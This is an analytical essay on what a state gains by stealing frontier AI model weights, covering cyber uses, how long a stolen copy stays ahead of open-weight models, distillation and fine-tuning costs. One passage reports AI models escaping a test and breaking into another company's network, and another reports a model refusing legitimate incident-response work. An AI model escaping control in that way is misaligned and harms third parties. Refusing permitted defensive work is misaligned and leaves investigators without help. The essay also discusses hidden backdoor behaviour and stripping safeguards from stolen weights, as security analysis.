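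Some developers restrict how even their own government uses their models. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sought limits on the Pentagon's use of the company's models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that officials responded by labelling the company a national security risk. A government with its own copy of a model does not have to negotiate such limits with the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards trained into a model and keep its capabilities. A thief also does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to be careful.

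Refusals get in the way of legitimate work too. Five senators discuss an example in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) about an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because an American frontier model refused too much of the work. A state's cyber defenders would have the same use for a model that doesn't refuse.

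A state can also use a private copy to look for weaknesses in the original. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors use. A stolen copy is identical to the original, not just similar. If a rival's companies and agencies rely on the hosted version, the thief can study its mistakes for months without sending the developer any requests.

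### Few runs or many

Cyber operations gain the most from a few good runs of the model, because one success can be worth months of effort and operators can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much of a cyberattack one model could carry out. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to a small group of partners because it was so good at finding security holes. AISI built a simulated corporate network and divided an attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, into 32 steps. It estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus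 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, built around industrial control technology, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed the second simulation, although it got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part.

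These tests were easier than real attacks. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, AISI gave the model access at the start, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from the results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The computing needed was tiny. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which is a third to a half of what one Huawei chip can process in a day, at the rate Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

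1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Ten attempts use at most a billion tokens, about as much as the 500 analysts in the earlier example use in a day. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, because on a real network the first failure may alert the defenders. But even if a real operation took a hundred times as many tokens, a few dozen servers could handle it within days. People are the scarcer resource. Someone has to gain initial access to the network, choose targets and use what the model finds, so a state with an experienced cyber service gains much more than one without.

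OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is on public sale, completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts in the May results, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview. The thief's lead over a paying customer on this test would therefore have been short, though the customer would have faced OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring.

A state can also get better answers by using more computing. Ord points out that the owner of a reasoning model can use a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else. A government with modest computing resources could therefore get better answers to its few most important questions than ordinary customers get to theirs. Ord cautions that many methods stop improving at some point, however much computing they use, but AISI found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

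Intelligence analysis comes second. A few servers are enough for several hundred analysts, who could use the model to read foreign documents, compare reports and look for contradictions. The gain is harder to measure than in cyber operations because an analyst may wait years to learn whether an assessment of another government's intentions was right, or never find out. Weapons research also needs few runs of the model, but the model speeds up only part of it because much of the work takes place in laboratories and on test ranges.

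Mass surveillance needs more chips. If ten million people each write 5,000 tokens a day, a model that reads all of it must process 50 billion tokens a day, enough to occupy 170 to 260 of the Huawei chips. Many governments could afford this, but sorting messages seldom takes a frontier model. A smaller open-weight model, which the state can download legally, would do most of the sorting at a fraction of the cost.

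Economy-wide automation comes last because it takes hundreds of thousands of chips and spreads the benefit thinly over a huge number of small tasks. Open-weight models can already do many of those tasks, and companies can use these models openly, so the stolen model adds only the difference in quality between it and the best free alternative. AI research is a separate case because the benefit depends on how much computing power is left over for experiments.

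### Access that nobody can withdraw

A customer can lose access to a frontier model within hours, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos model with extra safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June the American government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to the senators' letter, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions".

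The order cited powers to control technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Duncan wrote six days later that the government had still given no official explanation. Amazon had told officials that its researchers might have found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic believed this had prompted the order. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

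The Commerce Department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

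An ordinary business can survive losing access for eighteen days, about 5% of a year. An outside state faces a greater risk because its access is most likely to end during a conflict with the supplier's government, when it needs the model most, and nobody has to restore it after eighteen days. The supplier may also cut off a single customer. Duncan mentions that Anthropic revoked a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos after American officials grew concerned about the company, even though South Korea is an American ally.

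A stolen copy removes this risk almost completely. Bengio and colleagues note that websites can take down public weights, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Nobody can recall stolen weights from a government's data centre either, and backups cost very little. The chips are more vulnerable, because a foreign supplier can refuse to replace them when they fail.

Permanence alone is a poor reason to steal a model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has it permanently, without committing a crime or having to hide it. The senators expect companies and allied governments to protect themselves this way, by adopting Chinese models. A state would steal a model to have permanent access to something better than the open-weight models, and the value of that access depends on how long the stolen model stays better.

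### Keeping the copy secret

Some of these uses are much easier to keep secret than others. A few hundred cleared people can work with a stolen model in secret on a closed network for a long time, but among a hundred thousand civil servants, someone will eventually talk or recognize the model from its style. Public use is riskier still, because the developer could test the model with a secret phrase of the kind Banerjee describes. The thief could try to train such a marker away, but would not know which phrase to look for or whether the attempt had worked.

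A state could try to hide the theft by presenting the stolen model as a domestic one. That might be believable in China, where several companies already build models close to the frontier, but states with such an industry also have the least need for a stolen model. If a state with no AI industry suddenly offered a frontier model, foreign governments would ask where it came from.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies publicly accused six China-based firms of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation leaves traces with the developer because the copier has to send it a great many requests, whereas a thief who runs a stolen copy on their own computers sends none. The accusation is therefore good evidence that openly using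 a stolen model would have political consequences, but little evidence of whether anyone could detect secret use.

### Why selling access rarely pays

A thief avoids the cost of training, but this gives it no advantage on price. The developer has already spent that money, so in a price war it can keep selling as long as the price covers the cost of inference. The thief has to cover its own inference costs, which are probably higher. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could compete with OpenAI, because Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

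He allows one exception, a stolen model that is not yet on public sale and offers better value than any model already on the market. Even then, he assumes the developer would release its best model and win the customers back. But a developer may be reluctant to do that. Anthropic limited access to Mythos to prevent harmful use, and releasing it generally to undercut a thief would have removed that protection. The thief would still need customers willing to send their data to a foreign government, and chips that it did not need for its own work.

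Even in a home market where the developer doesn't sell, which looks more promising, the thief competes with open-weight models that local companies can run for the price of the computing. Any service offered to the public would also expose the theft.

Banerjee also considers whether a state could sell the weights themselves to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more. He doubts they are worth much, because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, the buyer couldn't profit from serving the model either, and the weights contain few research secrets. The seller also couldn't stop the buyer from making more copies, and each additional holder would make the model less exclusive and the theft harder to hide. Giving a close ally a copy in return for chips or intelligence might be worth the risk, though that would be more a political deal than a commercial one.

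### Working with a model one can't trust

A developer that can train a model to respond to a secret phrase can train other hidden behaviour into it in the same way. For example, it could make the model write subtly faulty code whenever a prompt suggests that the user is a foreign ministry. This is hypothetical, but a thief can't rule it out because testing can't cover every possible prompt.

Accidental flaws are a more ordinary worry. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, including its vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to mislead the model. The thief of a closed model has an additional problem, because the developer still has the weights. If the developer's government learned of the theft, it could use those weights to find text that misleads the model, then plant that text in documents the thief is likely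 to collect.

This matters less where people can check the results. A cyber unit can run code on an isolated machine and see whether it works, but an analyst who asks the model to summarize 10,000 intercepted documents can't check the summary without reading many of them. A careful government could have a second model from another developer review the same material and could keep the stolen one away from critical systems, though both precautions take up staff and chips.

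The thief also has to manage without the developer's help. If the model is on sale, the thief can read public guides to using it and published descriptions of its weaknesses, but for an unreleased model the thief may have only what the intruders took along with the weights. The thief also receives no repairs, whereas a developer that hosts a model can fix a fault for all its customers at once. The improvement that AISI measured between April and May, from 3 successful attempts in 10 to 6, came from a newer version of the same model, which a state that had copied the files in April would not have had.

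## How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model will answer the same questions equally well in five years, but by then it will probably be poor by the standards of the day. It starts to fall behind the developer's newest model at once, but for a while it stays ahead of the best model that anyone can download. After that, a state could get an equally good model for free, so the theft no longer gives it anything extra.

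### Falling behind the frontier

The research organization Epoch AI tracks the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A single benchmark can't measure progress for long, because strong models soon get nearly full marks. Epoch therefore fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

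Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

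Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, though it considers the data from before 2023 highly uncertain. It later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and only 6 for models that don't reason at length. At 14 points a year, a copy of the model that was best when it was stolen would be 7 points behind the frontier after six months and 28 points behind after two years.

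When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If that relationship still holds, then six months after a theft the newest models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the stolen model can, and after a year about seven times as long.

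Progress is less even than these averages suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 162 points in April 2026, and no model that Epoch had scored by early August was more than a point better. A state that had stolen GPT-5.5 Pro on its release day would still have been almost level with the public frontier more than three months later, whereas one that had stolen GPT-5.3 Codex, the record holder in February, would have fallen more than five points behind in eleven weeks. The scores also have wide margins of error, from 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and they change when Epoch refits the index. In May, Epoch had scored the same model at 159.

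The frontier's pace may also change. Globaia summarizes an assessment of Anthropic's research that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published on 5 November 2026. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. The assessment covers only Anthropic, which kept most of the evidence out of the published version, so nobody else can check the findings. If the frontier sped up to 28 points a year, a stolen copy would fall behind twice as fast.

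### Months of exclusive use

Falling behind the developer matters most to a state that competes with the developer's own country. A state that only wants the best model it can get would compare the copy with open-weight models, and the length of its advantage follows from three dates. Suppose intruders copy the weights *U* months before the developer releases the model. Open-weight developers take another *g* months after the release to match it, so the copy is better than anything free for *U* + *g* months after the theft. The thief can't use it for the first *d* of those months, which go on copying the files, porting the model to local chips and deploying it. That leaves

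months of exclusive advantage = U + g − d

With *g* = 4 and *d* = 2, a model stolen on its release day gives the thief a two-month advantage, and one stolen three months before release gives five months. A model stolen three months after release is useless by this measure, because an open-weight model will match it before the thief has it running.

The delay *d* depends on how the state uses the model. A cyber unit that needs one server might start within weeks if the state owns the same kind of chips as the developer, while a ministry that wants the model on thousands of desks might need most of a year. The same theft can therefore give the cyber unit several months of advantage and the ministry none.

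*U* depends on the developer's release policy, and recent policy has helped the thief. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 and released no model of that class to the public until Fable 5 in June. Even then, it restricted access to Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Holding back the most dangerous models for longer protects the public from customers who would misuse them, but it also lengthens the period in which a stolen copy has no public equal.

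A long delay before release extends the advantage only up to a point. Other developers keep making progress in the meantime, so an open-weight model could overtake the withheld one before it is released. Adding *U* to *g* therefore works for delays of a few months but overstates the advantage for longer ones.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Most of the uncertainty is in *g*. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months for the period since January, with an average gap of 8 points.

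These two figures are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year, closing an 8-point gap takes almost seven months, not four. Epoch itself compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A thief needs to know how long an open-weight model took to match or beat a given closed one, which can be counted directly from the scores Epoch AI published later in 2026. The table covers every reasoning model that set a record on the index and that an open-weight model had matched by early August. It dates Kimi K3 from the release of its weights, which Moonshot had announced for the end of July.

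| Closed model | Released | ECI | Matched by | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 8 |
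| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 6 |

The average lead over open-weight models is about seven months, which agrees with the 8-point gap. This figure is slightly too low because it leaves out models that no open-weight model had matched yet, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already five months old.

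Part of the difference from Epoch's four months probably comes from what counts as a match. Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of o3 in November 2025, well inside the margin of error, and counting that as a match would cut o3's lead from nine months to seven. The result also depends on whether the count starts from the closed model or the open one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, starts from each open-weight model and looks back to the earliest closed model that was at least as good. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, this puts the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. But the closed model in such a pair may be better than the open one, in which case its lead isn't over. yaroslavvb also notes that the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, already scored 60 points, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

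With *g* at seven months instead of four, every advantage grows by three months:

| Time of theft (d = 2) | Advantage if g = 4 | Advantage if g = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 5 months | 8 months |
| On release day | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3 months after release | none | 2 months |

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates from the autumn of 2026 that include about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model in cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu).

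The most careful study of cyber skills is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. On the simulated corporate network with the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as a weaker model of similar age. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

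AISI warns that the narrower gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A thief would prefer to steal a model like those. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

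Some earlier advances took much longer to copy than others. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of machine-learning tasks, found that open-weight models took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. The first highly capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. A good laboratory could reproduce the reasoning method fairly cheaply once it knew the method worked, whereas matching GPT-4 had required training a much larger model than most laboratories could afford. A stolen model will keep its lead longer if its strength comes from size or rare data.

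Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the open-weight models are. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively to do well on public tests, which would make the real gap larger than the index shows. AISI's tests could slightly understate the open-weight models' capabilities, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

By the time a stolen model loses its lead, the free alternative can already be very capable. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A state that wants this ability doesn't need to steal a model. It would have reason to steal a better one only for an operation that GLM-5.3 can't carry out and that can't wait another half a year.

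### Distillation as the rival route

Some of the open-weight models got close to the frontier by learning from closed ones. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The training works as in pretraining, except that the text comes from the teacher. For each answer, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

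loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and answer so far)

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The teacher can also act as an examiner. A developer can have it score the student's own attempts and use the scores for reinforcement learning.

Answers reveal much less than weights do. The teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, but a customer normally sees only the token selected. Developers also tend to hide or shorten the model's reasoning, which would be the best training material. The student learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of tasks in the prompts, but on other tasks it may copy the style of the teacher's answers without being able to get them right. Rare facts and skills that the prompts don't cover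 don't transfer.

The student's developer therefore needs a good base model of its own, and the computing power and staff to train it. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025) that people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. He points out that even if DeepSeek-R1 learned from OpenAI's o1, it was worse than OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks. He expects that attackers will still want the weights themselves in some cases, such as when the base model matters a lot. The counterargument is that developers now put a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning. If most of a model's value came from that phase, a rival could train the same habits into its own base model and get most of the benefit. It is not publicly known how much of a current model's ability comes from each phase.

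In September 2026 the American agencies CISA, NSA and FBI accused six companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to teach its models to reason. GPT-5.5 went on sale in April and Opus 4.8 at the end of May, so if the agencies are right, distillation can begin within weeks of a release.

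Anthropic published its own figures in February 2026. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, three of the companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and focused on programming and tool use. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader for reinforcement learning.

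The Chinese government calls such charges groundless and says that distillation is common. Help Net Security does describe it as a standard technique, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about whether the companies used false accounts to collect answers in violation of the sellers' terms. The evidence comes from the sellers, who can see the traffic but compete with the accused, and from agencies that have not published their raw data. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to be credible, and three American developers reported similar activity, but outsiders can't verify the numbers.

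Just Security concedes that the gain from any campaign is hard for outsiders to measure and depends on how well the laboratory fits the answers into its own training. Billions of tokens are few next to the trillions in a pretraining set, but each may be worth far more, since a good worked solution teaches more than an average web page.

Distillation can't replace a copy stolen before release, because nobody can distil a model before getting access to it. It also requires something close to a domestic AI program, which many outside states don't have. Those states still benefit, because most of the companies accused of distillation publish weights that anyone can download. In the formula, distillation shortens *g*, which reduces the value of stealing the weights.

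Developers are trying to lengthen their lead over open-weight models again. The agencies advise them to check customers' identities, to vary or shorten the reasoning they show, and to route suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 already sends requests to the older Opus 4.8 when its filters associate them with distillation. Such measures could also annoy honest customers. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of its filters, which also cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but Artificial Analysis triggered them in about 8% of its test tasks. If the defences work, open-weight models will take longer to catch up, and a stolen copy will keep its advantage longer.

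### Whether theft erases years of advantage

Current estimates put the leading American models at most months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. Just Security gives an average lead of seven months since 2023. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Stealing the best American model would move Chinese users forward by months, and the gap would begin to reopen with the next American release. Politicians who call for better security tend to describe a theft as the loss of the whole American lead, as Representative Khanna did in his letter to the AI companies, and some versions of this warning put the lead in years.

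The claim is closer to the truth for a country with a weaker AI industry. Mistral, the leading French developer, released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026. It scored 142.5 in Epoch AI's table, higher than any earlier Mistral model and about the same as o1 sixteen months before. France is an American ally, and Mistral serves here only as a measure of what domestic development achieves with a fraction of the leaders' resources. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, scored 161.7, so a state at Mistral's level would have gained 19 points by stealing it, more than a year of progress at the frontier. However, the same state could have gained more than 8 of those points without theft by downloading Kimi K2.6, which scored 151, so stealing GPT-5.5 Pro would have added about 11 more.

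A state with no developers might need a decade to build a frontier model on its own. Stolen weights would save it years of work, but open-weight models would save it most of that time as well, so theft adds only the last few months of progress.

A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal. If a model can break into networks that no free model can, a state needs only weeks to use it, and the access it gains may last for years after the model is out of date. This may be why the experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as their most important priority. The value of such a theft depends more on what the state does with its lead than on how long the lead lasts.

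### If open releases end or the frontier slows

A stolen model's advantage is short today largely because Chinese companies give away models that are nearly as good as the best, but they might stop. Alibaba has published many open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through paid access. A company that spends more on training has more reason to charge for the result, and a government that came to see open releases as dangerous could forbid them. A joint international project would probably have to restrict its members from releasing dangerous models, and if both the United States and China were members, few others could produce an open-weight model near the frontier.

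The effect on a stolen copy depends on how fast free models improve. If the copy starts *G* points above the best open-weight model, and open-weight models gain *r* points a year, they take

g = 12 × G ÷ r

months to match it. With a gap of 8 points and 14 points of progress a year, that gives the seven months found above. If open releases ended entirely, *r* would be zero and the copy would stay ahead of every free model indefinitely, even as it fell behind the developer's own. Whoever held it would then have something that no other outsider could get without a theft or a frontier program of their own.

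A joint project might also slow frontier development to leave time for safety work. Its members' models would then improve less each year, and a stolen copy would fall behind their newest model more slowly. The following scenarios all start with a stolen copy of the best model, which is 8 points above the best open-weight model.

| Scenario | Frontier, points a year | Open-weight models, points a year | Months until a free model matches the copy | Points behind the frontier after two years |
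|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 14 | 14 | 7 | 28 |
| Everyone slows by half | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the project slows by half | 7 | 14 | 7 | see below |
| Project slows by half, open releases end | 7 | 0 | never | 14 |
| Project pauses, open releases end | 0 | 0 | never | 0 |

If the project slows but open-weight developers don't, they gain 7 points a year on it and catch up after about 14 months. Open-weight models then become the frontier, and both the stolen copy and the project's own models fall behind. In practice, open-weight developers would probably slow down too, because they could no longer learn from a fast-moving leader, but nobody knows by how much.

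Today, an outside state that steals a model has to keep working hard to stay level. During a pause like the one in the last row, a single successful theft would keep it level with the joint project's members until the pause ended, without any further effort. The more completely a joint project controls the pace of AI and the release of weights, the more valuable a copy of those weights is to a state outside it. Members would need to guard the weights much better than companies do now, and to start before the slowdown.

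### Stealing again

A state could also keep up by stealing each new model. If it steals one every *k* months, on its release day, and needs *d* months to deploy it, the model in use is *d* months old at best and *d* + *k* months old just before the next replacement. On average it is

average age = d + k ÷ 2

months old. With *d* = 2, a theft every six months would keep the state five months, or about 6 points, behind the frontier. A theft once a year would leave it eight months, or about 9 points, behind. Open-weight models have been trailing by 8 points on average, so a state that stole one model a year would on average do slightly worse than one that simply downloaded the newest free model. It could of course do both and use whichever was better at the time. But annual theft is no substitute for an AI program while open releases continue, and a more frequent campaign would have to succeed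 again and again against a victim that has begun to notice.

In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, China steals one American model but fails to get the later, better ones. Readers have questioned whether a capable state would stop there. One of the story's writers has since agreed that a second theft was very plausible and called the decision to leave it out a toss-up. He left it out because, after the first theft, the company and the American government could make another much harder, fairly quickly and cheaply. He also reasoned that China was only two or three months behind in the story, so another copy would have gained it little, especially if the theft took a long time to prepare.

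A commentator who had read the draft disagreed. He guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of later reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights too. In the story, the company limits how much data can leave its data centres, so that copying the huge weights file would take more than three months. He has become less optimistic about this defence because the trend is toward smaller models, which are faster to copy, with more reinforcement learning.

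The result is sensitive to the limit on outgoing data. Three extra months of copying raise *d* from two to five. With *g* = 4, a model stolen starting on its release day would then be worse than a free one by the time it ran. With *g* = 7, it would still have a two-month advantage, or five months if the copying began three months before release. The defence therefore works best when open-weight models follow closely, and worst when the developer keeps a model unreleased for a long time, which is when the weights are most valuable.

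Neither of them has evidence, because no state is known to have stolen a frontier model. The case for hardening is that almost nobody needs direct access to the files. Brundage believes that good design could make stealing weights far more expensive than recreating them, while leaving the model useful to customers. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* rank two such measures among their top ten: hardware that protects a model while it is running, and tamper-resistant modules that hold the weights. Brundage wrote that the available hardware protection didn't yet work at the scale of real products, so a company that discovered a theft could not deploy it a week later.

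Security also slows research, as Brundage acknowledges, because fewer people can work with the model and each of them knows less. A company that tightened security after a theft might take longer to produce its next model, and the stolen copy would then stay useful for longer.

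## Fine-tuning and further training of a stolen model

A state that holds the weights can also change them. Newer models will overtake an unmodified copy within months, but further training could keep it competitive for longer or adapt it to tasks its developer did not anticipate. The most basic option is to improve the harness and leave the weights alone. The more ambitious options are, in ascending order, fine-tuning on a small dataset, reinforcement learning, continued pretraining on a large body of new text, and training a new model with the stolen one as its teacher.

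Nobody has published an account of improving a stolen frontier model. The nearest evidence comes from companies that legally improve open-weight models. The best documented is Cursor, which makes a programming tool. It trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, into a coding model called Composer 2.

### A better harness

Improving the harness takes a few good software engineers, a set of realistic tasks for measuring progress, and enough chips to run the model on those tasks. The engineers change how the model searches files, which tools it has, which parts of its earlier work it sees, and when it has to check its results. They can reverse any change that hurts performance, and the model can't lose old skills because its weights stay the same.

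*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) compares other companies' models' scores in Cursor's harness with the scores their developers published. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test built from real software bugs, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in Moonshot's published results. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8% in Cursor's harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's published results. Part of that second difference came from three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters refused. A thief's first harness could easily lower the model's score by ten points. But GLM-5 scored slightly higher in Cursor's harness than in its developer's own results, so outsiders can sometimes match the original.

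DeepSeek V4 Pro looks like a far larger example. On the programming test DeepSWE, the April preview scored 12.8% and the August version 62.7%. DeepSeek kept the same model structure but tested the August version in a new harness. Its own documents don't support the conclusion that the harness and faster inference produced the gain on unchanged weights. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) and release announcement claim better agent skills without giving a cause, and the model card mentions only the preview's "structure", which can stay the same while every weight changes. For the smaller V4 Flash, updated two weeks earlier, the log states that DeepSeek kept the architecture and size and repeated only the post-training, which changes the weights.

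V4 Pro probably got the same treatment. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also rose from 37.7% to 42.7% without tools, a setting where a harness does almost nothing. The new harness may still explain part of the jump on DeepSWE, since the card doesn't list the harness used for the preview's score. The other addition, a module that predicts several tokens ahead for the full model to check in one pass, speeds up the answers but shouldn't improve them.

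### The arithmetic of training

All the higher rungs involve training, and a simple rule gives the approximate amount of computing:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

To process one token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. This total of about six operations per weight leaves out some of the work of relating distant tokens to one another, so it underestimates the computation needed for very long texts.

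For a model with 50 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens of new text, the rule gives

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ operations

An accelerator that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 24 years. A thousand of them would need 7.5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about nine days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $420,000.

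Pretraining the same model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 260 days on the same thousand chips, and cost $12.5 million. DeepSeek used slightly more text for V4, over 32 trillion tokens according to NVIDIA. These figures cover a single run that works the first time, and exclude the experiments a developer needs to decide how to set it up. The run would take longer on weaker chips.

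Training also requires a minimum number of chips to provide enough memory, which the rule doesn't account for. The chips must hold the weights, the gradients, the optimizer's two averages and usually a more precise copy of the weights, which in a common setup takes 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters then needs about 26 terabytes, which would fill more than 180 H200s before they processed any text, whereas eight can run the same model at 4 bits per parameter.

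### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning avoids most of that memory. In the most popular method, low-rank adaptation, engineers freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. Where the model has a grid of weights *W*, they use

W′ = W + B × A

in which *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* measures 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67 million numbers. With *B* at 8,192 by 16 and *A* at 16 by 8,192, the correction contains only 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The optimizer needs averages only for those numbers, so two or three servers could fine-tune a very large model.

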